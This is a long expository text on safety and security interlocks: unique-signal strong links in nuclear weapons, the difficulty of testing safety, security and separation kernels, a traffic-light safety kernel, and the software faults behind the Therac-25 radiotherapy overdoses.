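The remedy is to put 12 As and 12 Bs in the pattern. If p is the chance of an A, the chance of the whole pattern is p¹² × (1 − p)¹², or [p(1 − p)]¹². The product p(1 − p) is largest when p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the chance of the pattern can never exceed (1/4)¹², which is again 1 in 16.8 million. Any bias towards A or B makes a match less likely, so the designers no longer need to know the bias.

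This argument covers only sources in which each event is independent of the one before. The pattern ABABAB… has equal numbers of As and Bs, but a live wire swinging between two contacts could easily produce it. The designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that AA, AB, BA and BB occur about equally often. A 24-event pattern contains 23 overlapping pairs, so the counts can be 6, 6, 5 and 6. Spray and Cooper's formula then gives a source in which each event depends only on the one before at most about a 1 in 8 million chance of producing the pattern.

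Balanced pairs do not protect against a source in which each event depends on more than the one before it. The pattern ABBAABBA…, for example, passes both tests but is still regular. The designers therefore added rules based on engineering judgement, such as no more than four identical events in a row, few repeated strings and no symmetry between the two halves. A computer search of all possible patterns left only tens of candidates. The rules are unproven, and Spray and Cooper allow for hidden weaknesses that make a match 100 to 1,000 times as likely. Even then, a random source would have at most about a 1 in 17,000 chance of producing a match.

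The two strong links in one weapon also need different patterns. If the patterns were the same, one stray connection could carry a signal from the first strong link to the second, and an accident that opened one would open both.

Some weapons need a strong link that the crew can reset and try again. This weakens the protection because a faulty circuit could trigger repeated tries, so the chance that any one try succeeds by accident must be smaller in proportion to the number of tries. The designers of one such device assumed that a fault could operate it continuously for 30 days, and gave it a pattern of 47 events.

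### Removing the wiring from the trusted base

The signal travels from the crew to the weapon through the cables, connectors and computers of an aircraft or missile. Engineers could not practically prove that all this equipment behaves safely in every crash, and they would have to repeat the work after every modification. The unique signal makes this analysis unnecessary. In Spray and Cooper's scheme, only the device that supplies the pattern and the strong link that checks it must behave predictably in an accident.

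The exemption holds only if the communication channel carries one event at a time, stores no information about the correct pattern, and treats every event the same way, without counting positions.

A stored copy of the pattern is dangerous for two reasons. A single fault could release the complete pattern, whereas an accident would otherwise have to produce 24 correct events in a row by chance. The channel could also use the stored information to filter out or correct wrong events, which would prevent the strong link from locking when it should. To find such information, an engineer can list what would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Any part of the channel on that list contains information it should not have.

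The pattern must therefore come from outside. Spray and Cooper recommend keeping it in a separate component, such as a plug-in memory key, that the operator inserts only when the weapon is to be used. Crews train with a simple repeating pattern, because the electronics might store the real pattern during an exercise and still hold it when a live weapon is connected.

Designers did not always follow this advice. One input system let the operator type eight characters on an ordinary keyboard, which electronics then expanded into the 47-event pattern. There are about 141 trillion sequences of 47 events but only about 4.3 billion sequences of eight such characters. The electronics also had to store information about how to build the pattern. They could not pass on a simple alternating sequence, which a damaged circuit might well produce and which would have locked the strong link. In many such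 systems the expansion happened close to the weapon, so the channel leading to it became critical again.

The table sets out the trusted base for preventing an accidental detonation before the crew has entered the signal.

| Part | Is it in the trusted base? | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier and strong links | Yes | Keep energy out until a weak link has failed |
| Weak link | Yes | Fail permanently before the barrier and strong links do |
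| Device that supplies the pattern | Yes | Keep the pattern out of the system until the crew inserts it |
| Crew | Yes | Refrain from inserting the pattern by mistake |
| Cables and computers in between | No, if they follow the three rules | Nothing, as far as accidents are concerned |

This trusted base applies to accidents, not sabotage. The pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, because keeping it secret would not help against accidents such as fires. Preventing deliberate unauthorised use requires separate controls with their own trusted base.

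### Why nobody can test safety in

A manufacturer cannot practically demonstrate the accident target by burning and crushing weapons. Donnell writes that it is "impossible to test-in safety". The tests destroy the hardware and cost too much, suitable facilities do not exist for every condition, and no number of tests could cover all possible accidents.

Brewer (2018) states in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* that about 700 tests without a failure would provide only 50% confidence that one safety subsystem meets its target of a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and only for one set of conditions. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing 693 tests in a row is 0.999⁶⁹³, or about one half. A subsystem that just misses the target would therefore pass them all about half the time. Directly demonstrating a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failure with the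 same confidence would take about 693,000 tests.

Brewer therefore says that engineers "assert" nuclear safety. They base the assertion on physical properties such as melting temperatures, on limited tests, on quality control and on expert judgement. A separate assessment group at Sandia, with its own funding and managers, has challenged these assertions since 1968.

The step from one in a thousand to one in a million is the part of the argument most open to doubt, because it requires independent failures. In another presentation, *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, Brewer (2014) warns analysts not to assume independence where data are scarce. A single lightning strike can melt one part, short another and push a third into an unsafe position. Designers can reduce the danger by making the safeguards differ in materials, type of energy or timing. For example, one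 interlock might take ten seconds to operate, while another locks again after 0.3 seconds unless it gets its signal. These differences make independence more plausible but do not measure it. Engineers therefore have reasons for claiming one in a million, but nobody has observed that frequency.

### The 32 accidents

The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Official sources list 32 accidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, including crashes, fires and explosions of the conventional charge. This record provides little support for the safety of the modern design, though it is often the first evidence people cite that the weapons are safe.

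Several of the accidents involved early weapons without their capsules in place. According to the official list from the Department of Defense and Department of Energy, such a weapon could not produce a nuclear detonation even if its explosive went off. These accidents confirm the accepted view that removing the capsule works.

Nearly all the other accidents on the list happened before the new safeguards existed. According to a history from Sandia National Laboratories, the first weapon with the enhanced design was the B61-5 bomb of 1977, three years before the last accident on the list. The design was introduced slowly because retrofits cost money and the military feared that an extra switch might stop a weapon from working when needed. In the mid-1970s, reviewers of the stockpile could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some accidents, and Sandia identified four weapon types that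 needed urgent attention. According to Weaver, only half the stockpile had the enhanced design by 1990. In 1998 the oldest weapons still lacked strong links with unique signals.

The 32 accidents are also far too few to show that the weapons meet the target of a one-in-a-million chance of detonation per accident. If all 32 had been equally severe tests of the same design, each with a 9% chance of detonation, the United States would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through them without one. The record therefore gives reasonable grounds to reject only chances above about 9% per accident. Weaver makes the same point by citing the physicist Richard Feynman's remark about the space shuttle that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

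The official count of nuclear weapons accidents leaves out many close calls. Eric Schlosser, who wrote a history of these accidents, says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) that the total depends heavily on how one defines an accident. In 2008, a fire in a Minuteman missile silo in Wyoming burned cables leading to the missile and went unnoticed for five days, but it did not damage the warhead.

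The accidents offer some evidence that the bombs were "one-point safe", meaning that an explosion starting at a single point in the conventional charge is very unlikely to produce a nuclear yield. At Palomares in Spain in 1966, the conventional explosive in two bombs went off when they hit the ground, and at Thule in Greenland in 1968, a fire destroyed four bombs. Both accidents spread radioactive material, but neither caused a nuclear detonation. They offer little evidence about strong links or unique signals, because those bombs had neither.

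### Logic that radiation can upset

Strong links have been mechanical because engineers can predict how mechanical parts respond to damage. Many other dangerous actions now depend on software, which is harder to predict. Another Sandia paper, *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026), applies related ideas to electronic controllers. Its examples are civilian, such as opening the outer door of a space station's airlock.

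A charged particle that passes through a chip can turn a stored 0 into a 1. If the altered bit belongs to a memory address, the processor may jump straight to the instructions for the dangerous action. If the bit records the result of a check, the program may treat a failed check as passed. Adding more checks in a row does not necessarily help, because the particle can alter the output of the last one regardless of what the earlier checks found.

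Williams's design divides the dangerous action into at least three hardware steps and puts a check before each. It requires three messages from at least two independent sources outside the controller: authorisation from a person, sensor evidence that conditions are right, and the command to act. In the airlock, the sensors would confirm that the inner door is shut and that the pressure is equal on both sides of the outer door.

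The hardware that opens the door starts in a state where it cannot accept settings. The software makes it configurable after the authorisation arrives, then configures it after the sensor evidence arrives, ideally using data from the messages. The final command supplies the remaining data. The controller never stores the codes in advance, for the same reason that a weapon's communication channel must not store the unique signal. It also should not simply compare an incoming code with a stored correct one, because a single altered bit could reverse the result.

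If a particle makes the program jump to its last step before anyone has authorised the action, the hardware does not respond because it has not been configured. If a short circuit then switches the hardware on as a second fault, it still lacks the data that only the messages contain. After a failure, the controller needs a new authorisation and does not retry automatically, because a lost acknowledgement could lead it to perform the action twice. This design risks leaving an authorised action undone in order to avoid performing an unintended one.

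Williams supports the design by working through tables of possible state changes, and does not report experiments that expose real hardware to radiation. The analysis covers two independent faults, but not three or more. It also excludes cyberattacks, in which an attacker can send exactly the messages that an accident would be unlikely to produce.

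## Security kernels and safety kernels, 1972 to 1995

Strong links relied on accidents being very unlikely to produce one particular sequence of 24 events. In the early 1970s the US Air Force had a harder problem, because a person trying to steal secrets from a shared computer would search for the right sequence. Work on this problem produced a general theory of software interlocks, and in the 1980s researchers began to ask whether the theory could also prevent accidents.

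### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers because separate machines for each level were expensive. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this. Operating systems of the time had controls against accidents and errors, but a user with permission to write programs could bypass them and take over the machine.

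Every known "tiger team", a group that tests a system by trying to break into it, had succeeded. But Anderson considered such tests poor evidence of security, because a team's failure would show only that its members had not found a flaw. Confidence had to come from the design, as it did with nuclear weapons.

The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The checking mechanism must handle every request, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. These three requirements reappear in Wagner's list for a trusted base.

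Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware did not check every request. GCOS as a whole did not meet the requirements either, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

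The panel called the software part of a reference monitor a "security kernel". The concept assumes that the computer has identified its users correctly, that the hardware works, and that people protect the building and the communication lines. It also assumes that no programmer has hidden a way round the checks, so the panel wanted staff with security clearances to write the critical code in a secure environment.

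### The guard and the building

In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) explains the reference monitor with an office analogy. Clerks with different clearances work in separate rooms and fetch folders from vaults along a central hallway, where a guard checks each trip. A clerk may take information only from vaults at or below the clerk's level and deposit it only in vaults at or above that level.

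If the rooms had connecting doors, clerks could exchange secrets without meeting the guard, however careful the guard was. Rushby concludes that only correctness is a property of the guard. The building has to ensure that clerks cannot avoid or interfere with the guard. The layout of the corridors could even replace the guard, if each clerk's door led only to the vaults that clerk was allowed to use. The series switch in an oven door works this way.

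Secrets can leak even when a guard checks every trip. Suppose the Unclassified vault holds 26 folders of different sizes, and its filing clerk knows which ones visitors take. A visitor with Secret clearance makes six permitted trips and takes the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders. Read as letters of the alphabet, these numbers spell ENIGMA, so a secret word has reached the filing clerk, who has no clearance. Security engineers call such a route a covert channel, and because of it the filing clerk has to be trustworthy too.

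### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Jerome Saltzer worked on Multics, an early multi-user system. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), he published five design principles from this work in 1974 and expanded the article into a tutorial with Michael Schroeder in 1975. Six of the tutorial's eight principles apply directly to interlocks and isolation, and all six have counterparts in older machines or in weapons.

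| Principle | What it requires | A counterpart outside computing |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection small and simple | A door switch in series with an oven's transformer |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | A fence whose only entrance is an interlocked gate |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it | A signal that shows stop unless current flows through the track circuit |
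| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where possible | Two strong links with different patterns |
| Least privilege | Give each program only the access it needs | Weapon cables and computers that never store the unique signal |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy to use correctly | A setting-up mode that gives workers no reason to tape down a guard switch |

Fail-safe defaults can determine the order of steps in a program. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) describes an example from the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A program marks measurements from a nuclear reactor as "tripped" if they are beyond their limits, and certain combinations of tripped measurements shut the reactor down. The obvious version starts with every measurement marked as normal, so if it stalls halfway, dangerous measurements it has not reached are still marked as normal.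 A safer version starts with every measurement marked as tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limit. If this version stalls, the likely result is an unnecessary shutdown.

### Programs that had to break the rules

In principle, a security kernel lets engineers ignore all other software when they judge whether a system is secure, but some ordinary programs could not do their jobs under the kernel's rules. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives the example of a program that manages a printer queue. The program has to read files at every level of secrecy, so it runs at the highest level. After printing an unclassified file it should delete the copy, but deleting counts as writing, and the kernel forbids a program to write at a level below its own. Designers therefore exempted the print program from the rule and called it a "trusted process".

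The ACCAT Guard relied heavily on such exemptions. It passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one, and a security officer had to approve each message going down. Its kernel allowed information to flow only upwards, so downward messages, the only ones that could reveal secrets, had to go through trusted processes that bypassed it. Verifying these processes took far more effort than the designers had planned.

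The kernel and the trusted processes together became known as the trusted computing base, a term the US Department of Defense used in the "Orange Book", its criteria for evaluating secure systems. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) extends the analysis beyond the code. If a component is in the trusted computing base, so is everything it depends on. The system also relies on the officers who set access levels and on authorised readers, who could give secrets to a newspaper. If the system must stay available, it also relies on the power supply.

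The council also describes a way to take large programs out of the trusted base. A company might use a complicated word processor to prepare purchase orders. If a small separate program displays the finished order and asks the user to confirm it, the company has to trust only the small program and the user's attention. A fault in the word processor can still produce a wrong order, but the user has a chance to reject it.

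### Separate machines inside one computer

In a 1981 paper, Rushby argued that the trouble with trusted processes comes from trying to make one kernel enforce one policy everywhere. He proposed first designing the system as a set of separate computers, each with its own job and rules.

The main example is a device that encrypts data on its way from a computer to a network. A "red" component handles the unencrypted data and passes it through an encryption unit to a "black" component, which handles the network. Red must also send black some unencrypted information along a bypass, such as the headers that show where the data should go. The danger is that red could send the users' data along the bypass too.

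The red software is too large to verify, so the designers put a simple program called a censor in the bypass. It passes only messages that look like legitimate headers. If the four components sit in separate boxes with no other wires between them, the censor is the only software that must work to keep the data secret, though the encryption unit and the wiring must work too. A faulty red component could still leak a little information by varying the headers, and the censor only limits how fast.

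A separation kernel must give each component running on one computer an environment that behaves exactly like a computer of its own, connected to the other components only through the intended channels. The kernel contains no rules about secrecy.

This requirement is precise enough to prove. Let X be the state of the shared computer before it carries out an operation for red, and Y the state afterwards. Let RED(X) be everything about X that red can observe, and BLACK(X) everything that black can observe. The kernel must satisfy

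RED(Y) = the result of red's operation on a private machine in state RED(X)

BLACK(Y) = BLACK(X).

The operation must have the same effect for red as it would on a private machine, and black must be unable to detect it. Four other conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

These conditions describe total isolation, but real components need to communicate. Rushby deals with this by cutting the permitted channels for the proof. Suppose red writes messages to a shared area of memory and black reads them there. The analyst replaces this area with two, one that red writes to and one that black reads from. If the proof now shows that red and black are completely isolated, the shared area must have been the only channel between them.

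A British military research establishment at Malvern built a separation kernel that occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. It was small because its designers left out most of what an operating system normally does. Each component had a fixed area of memory, and no device could write to memory directly. The kernel did not schedule the components, so each one ran until it gave up the processor.

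A component that never gave up the processor would therefore stop all the others. Rushby treats this as a reliability problem rather than a security problem, since a stopped system reveals no secrets. It would be a safety problem if one of the stopped components had to apply a brake. In *OS Perspective of MCS Safety*, Heiser (2026) covers computers that run critical and less critical software side by side. Heiser requires that a critical component's certification not depend on how less critical components behave, and argues that this includes how much time they take.

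### Rushby's condition

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a kernel could guarantee safety as well as security. The answer was that it can rigorously rule out certain faults of commission. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, writes Rushby's condition as

∀α ∈ op\*: P(α).

Here op is the set of operations that any part of the system can carry out, inside or outside the kernel, and op\* is the set of all sequences of such operations. P is the safety predicate, which is true as long as the system is safe. The condition requires P to hold after every sequence α. These sequences include everything that faulty or malicious software outside the kernel could do, so engineers do not have to show that this software works.

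The proof for the three-lever junction has the same form. An operation is an attempt to move a lever, and P is the condition that the levers are in one of the four safe combinations. P holds in whatever order the signaller tries the levers, even if the signaller is careless or trying to cause a crash.

The kernel must also control every variable in P. A lever frame controls the levers, so it can guarantee that levers 1 and 2 are never both reversed, but it cannot by itself guarantee the position of the points, because the rod connecting a lever to the points can break.

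The condition excludes faults of omission because op\* also contains the sequences in which the outside software does nothing useful. Suppose P required a signal to clear within five minutes of a train's arrival. If the signaller never pulls the lever, P becomes false, and the frame cannot pull the lever itself. A kernel affects the rest of the system by limiting what it can do. Rushby's 1993 survey gives the example of enforcing the order "ready, aim, fire". A kernel can prevent the firing program from running before the aiming program, but it cannot make the aiming program aim correctly.

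### What a monitor can enforce

The computer scientist Fred Schneider later proved a general limit on monitors that watch a program and stop it just before it breaks a rule. According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, which date the theorem to 2000, such monitors can enforce only "safety properties".

In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule whose violation always happens at a definite point and cannot be undone. "No program sends a message after reading a secret file" is an example, because a program breaks the rule at the moment it sends the forbidden message. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer could still come however long a request has waited, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

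Rushby's condition leads to a similar limit. Since op\* contains the beginning of every longer sequence, P has to hold at each step, and a system cannot break P and make up for it later.

Schneider's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because some safety properties are impossible to enforce. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, explain why by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The passing of time belongs to the second group. They compare two rules:

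- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time.
- The system must deliver an answer within three units of time after each request.

A monitor can enforce the waiting period by blocking logins until enough time has passed, but it cannot enforce the deadline. After three units, the system has not yet broken the rule and may still answer in time, so a monitor that stopped it by then would also stop runs that were about to meet the deadline. At the next tick, the deadline has passed and the monitor can no longer prevent the violation.

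Missing a deadline is a fault of omission, even though the rule against it is technically a safety property. To prevent such faults, a safeguard must be able to act on its own. The National Research Council describes a lift brake that stops the lift whenever it exceeds a fixed speed, no matter what the control software does. The council calls this brake a "safety kernel", a broader use of the term than Rushby's. Because the brake can fail to act when needed, its probability of failure on demand matters in a way that it does not for a kernel that only rejects requests.

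### A kernel for traffic lights

Ammann's paper applies Rushby's condition to traffic lights. The basic rules are simple, but a controller also has to handle vehicle sensors, network messages, emergency vehicles and burnt-out lamps, and its source code can exceed 10 megabytes. Ammann proposes putting a small kernel inside the controller and requiring all other software to go through it to change a light.

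The starting point is a relation called *conflict*, which lists the pairs of directions whose traffic could collide. Take a junction where a side road S meets a main road with eastbound traffic E and westbound traffic W. E and W can move together, but neither can move at the same time as S, so

conflict = {(E, S), (S, E), (W, S), (S, W)}.

The conflict relation must be symmetric, so if E conflicts with S, then S conflicts with E. Formal analysis showed that it must also be irreflexive, meaning that no direction conflicts with itself. A mistaken entry (E, E) would keep the eastbound light red forever.

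The safety predicate P has four parts, and all of them must hold:

1. For every pair (d₁, d₂) in *conflict*, the light for d₁ or the light for d₂ is red.
2. A light may change from red only after every conflicting direction has been red for its own clearance time, which lets vehicles leave the junction.
3. A light may change from yellow only after its own yellow time.
4. After an error, the lights must flash for a minimum period before normal operation can resume.

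The first part is an invariant, a statement that must be true in every state. It does not apply while the lights flash at start-up or after an error, when drivers have to give way to each other. The second and third parts apply to changes, so the kernel records when each light last changed.

The kernel offers seven operations, three of which change a single light. Before turning a light green, for instance, the kernel checks that this light and all conflicting lights are red and that the conflicting lights have been red long enough. The proof that P always holds resembles the one for the three-lever junction. Each operation that could break part of P checks the relevant condition first, and software outside the kernel cannot change the variables.

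Ammann deliberately left one timing rule, the minimum green time set by traffic engineers, out of the kernel. A shorter green is not dangerous, because drivers still get their full yellow, and an approaching ambulance may require one. Including the rule would have blocked a useful action without preventing any harm.

#### Five seconds instead of six

Traffic lights already had a monitor, a separate hardware unit that watches the controller's outputs and switches the lights to flashing if it detects a dangerous combination. The monitor also checks that yellow and clearance together last at least 2.6 seconds. This limit is the same for every junction, so raising it would delay traffic at junctions that do not need a higher one.

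Suppose a traffic engineer has specified 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of clearance for eastbound traffic, 6 seconds in all. The westbound light has been red for some time, and faulty software tries to turn the side road's light green a second too early.

| Time | Requested change | External monitor | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Eastbound to yellow | Accepts | Accepts |
| 4 s | Eastbound to red | Accepts | Accepts, because yellow has lasted 4 seconds |
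| 5 s | Side road to green | Accepts, because 5 is more than 2.6 | Rejects, because eastbound has been red for only 1 second |
| 6 s | Side road to green | Accepts | Accepts |

The kernel catches the error because it has the settings for this junction. It stops the command before it reaches the lamps and can record that the software was at fault. The external monitor is still necessary, because a short circuit can light two conflicting greens even if every command was correct. In Rushby's terms, the kernel controls the commands but not the lamps. The trusted base for the real junction therefore includes the lamp wiring, the clock and the engineer who entered the conflicts and times.

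#### A safe junction that is stuck

Ammann also considers a published traffic-light program in which other researchers had found a fault. The program starts with green for east-west traffic and red for north-south traffic. It later turns the north-south light from green to red without a yellow. If the program made its requests in the same order and ignored the rejections, the kernel's rules would lead to the following result.

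| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Turn east-west yellow | Accepted |
| One second later, turn east-west red | Rejected: yellow must last at least 3 seconds |
| Turn north-south green | Rejected: east-west is not red |
| Turn north-south red | Rejected: only a yellow light can turn red |
| Turn east-west green | Rejected: only a red light can turn green |

P holds throughout, but east-west stays yellow and north-south stays red until the program makes an acceptable request. Ammann leaves open what should happen after a rejection, but suggests that the kernel could report an error or keep a log. The National Research Council makes a related point about a traffic light. A light that stays red in all directions meets its specification, but drivers lose patience and start to ignore it. The controller's fault of omission can then lead drivers to take the dangerous action themselves.

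Ammann presents the kernel as evidence that the method is feasible, and does not report installing it in a real controller. The proofs are informal sketches. The printed program also mistakenly swaps the possible values of two variables, "mode" and "status". A compiler would catch this, but it shows that a correct specification does not guarantee correct code, even in a very small component.

### A surgical device and a reactor

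At the University of Virginia, Kevin Wika and John Knight tried the idea on more complicated equipment. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) draws on their work on software for the Magnetic Stereotaxis System, an experimental neurosurgical device that uses magnetic fields to move a small magnet through brain tissue. *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* (Wika, 1995) adds the university's nuclear reactor as a second case study.

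Wika and Knight's main difficulty was the software around the kernel. Their work on the surgical device convinced them that a safety kernel would usually have to run alongside a large amount of software that was unreliable or of unknown quality. Rushby's condition allows outside software to do anything except change the kernel's own variables, so the guarantee fails if a faulty operating system can overwrite the kernel's memory. Operating-system kernels with machine-checked proofs later offered a stronger foundation. Wika reports that the safety kernel could enforce its policies reliably despite certain component failures, but does not claim this for every failure.

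Cost was another obstacle, because developers write most safety-critical software for one device and cannot easily reuse it. Wika and Knight looked for general classes of safety policy that engineers could adapt by changing parameters. Engineers would write the policies in a special language, and a translator would turn them into the kernel's source code. This saves work and avoids some programming errors, but the translator becomes part of the trusted base unless somebody checks its output.

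Wika concludes that a kernel can enforce "a significant set of safety policies" directly related to operating the device. For example, a kernel could enforce a limit on the current in a magnet coil by comparing each command with the limit. It could not ensure that the surgeon has chosen a safe path through the brain, because that depends on medical facts the kernel does not control. Wika also demonstrates that several methods of analysis and testing are feasible for verifying a kernel, but this does not prove that the finished kernel is correct.

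## The Therac-25 accidents, 1985 to 1987

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. The machine relied on its ordinary control software for much of what electrical and mechanical interlocks had done on earlier machines. It had no safety kernel, which is meant to be small enough to verify so that nobody has to trust the software around it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

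### One beam, two treatments

A medical linear accelerator produces a beam of electrons, which can treat tumours near the skin. To reach deeper tissue, the machine directs the electrons at a target that converts their energy into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter called a flattener evens out the X-ray beam but absorbs much of it. X-ray treatment therefore needs about 100 times the electron current used in electron treatment.

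The Therac-25 carried the equipment for each treatment on a turntable with three positions.

| Turntable position | What is in the path of the beam | Electron current |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Magnets that spread the beam by scanning it, and an ion chamber that measures it | Low |
| X-ray | Target, flattener and another ion chamber | About 100 times higher |
| Field light | A mirror and a lamp, for positioning the patient | None expected |

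The beam must match the turntable, because if the high current flows without the target and flattener in place, a concentrated electron beam reaches the patient.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French partner, CGR. Both were based on designs that had worked without a computer, and they kept the usual hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks. Three small switches reported the turntable's position to the computer, and software checked whether the beam could safely come on. Nearly all of this software was in the trusted base. One programmer had written it over several years, reusing routines from the earlier machines.

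### The six patients

Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (2 grays).

| Date | Place | Estimated overdose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip because of the overdose |
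| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and tissue death; recovered after surgery with minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysed; died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's simulation | Died on 1 May of injuries to the brain |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

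The doses are uncertain, because different clinics obtained very different results when they simulated the faults.

The machine stopped in these accidents, but often too late and with a misleading message. At Tyler in March, the console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units when the operator had requested 202. The beam was so intense that it saturated the ion chambers, and they gave a low reading. The machine classed the event as a "pause", which an operator could clear by pressing P. With the intercom broken and the video monitor unplugged, the operator did so while the patient was getting up to fetch help, and the beam hit him again.

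Operators routinely pressed P to resume treatment after a stop. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the software allowed five restarts before it required a full reset. So many stops had proved harmless that operators had good reason to treat the next one as a false alarm. One operator testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

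### Eight seconds at Tyler

Both Tyler accidents began with a typing error that the operator corrected quickly. The software ran several tasks at once, and they communicated through shared variables without proper coordination. Leveson and Turner explain the fault from AECL's own description:

1. The operator types "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and moves to the bottom line of the screen. One task marks the data entry as complete.
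2. A second task loads the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. Within those 8 seconds the operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom line.
4. A third task reads the corrected entry and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The second task should notice the edit, but a coding error makes it stop looking after the first short delay in setting the magnets. It finds the entry marked as complete and moves on, with the X-ray settings still loaded.

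The screen now shows electron mode and the turntable is in the electron position, but the beam has the settings for X-rays. The software apparently had no check for this mismatch.

After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, four days before the second accident. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54, and found that it depended on typing speed. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

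As a temporary fix, AECL told clinics to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and hold its contacts open with electrical tape. This would stop operators from making the dangerous edit, but it added no check for the mismatch itself. The FDA objected that AECL's letter to clinics described neither the defect nor its hazards.

### Every 256th check at Yakima

The 1987 accident at Yakima involved a different fault. The operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, and then had to press a "set" button or type "set" to move it back for treatment.

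While the machine waited, a set-up routine ran several hundred times. Another routine checked the turntable only if a variable called Class3 was not zero. On each pass the set-up routine added 1 to Class3, apparently just to keep it from being zero. But Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to 0 and the software skipped the turntable check.

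According to Leveson and Turner, the operator gave the "set" command when Class3 was zero. The software turned on the full beam with the turntable still in the field-light position. No target was in place and nothing scanned the beam, which scattered off the mirror onto the patient. The fix was to set Class3 to the same nonzero value on every pass.

This check lacked complete mediation because one request in every 256 bypassed it. Rushby's condition for a safety kernel would have exposed the fault because it covers sequences such as 256 passes followed by a badly timed command. Ordinary testing is unlikely to produce that sequence. Ed Miller, an FDA official, concluded that designers must prevent catastrophic results even when an undiscovered timing error occurs.

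Nobody has established which faults caused the first three overdoses. The Hamilton accident resembled the one at Yakima in 1987, and Miller thought they probably had the same cause.

### The fault that blew fuses

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, investigated whether the older Therac-20 had the same fault. The centre used its machine to teach students. Whenever a new class began, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week, and then the problem stopped for months. Borger found that new students edited the treatment settings in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The cause was the same software error as in the Therac-25.

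When the error occurred on the Therac-20, independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

The comparison shows that the software error alone was not enough to harm a patient, and that a hardware safeguard could stop its effects even though nobody knew the error existed. Borger could trigger the fault and see the protection work, which is stronger evidence than a difference in accident records alone.

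Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 does not give a failure rate for hardware interlocks, which would require a count of how often the fault occurred on all Therac-20s, including any occasions when the circuits did not respond. The two machines also differed in design, energy and parts of their software, so the interlocks may not explain the whole difference in their records. The comparison concerns only the editing error at Tyler and does not show whether a Therac-20 would have prevented the field-light accident at Yakima.

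The interlocks also hid the error so well that the centre tolerated blown fuses from the day it acquired the machine. If someone had investigated the fuses earlier, AECL might have learned of the fault before it killed anyone.

### An analysis without the software

AECL had analysed the Therac-25's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained, so the fault tree did not include the possibility of a working computer running a faulty program. AECL also assumed that software does not wear out, which is true, and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles.

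The tree did contain a box labelled "Computer selects wrong mode", with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL gave no justification for the number. If it was the probability per treatment, then by the arithmetic Brewer applied to nuclear weapons, demonstrating it with even 50% confidence would take about 170 million treatments without a failure. The Tyler machine had treated just over 500 patients before its first accident.

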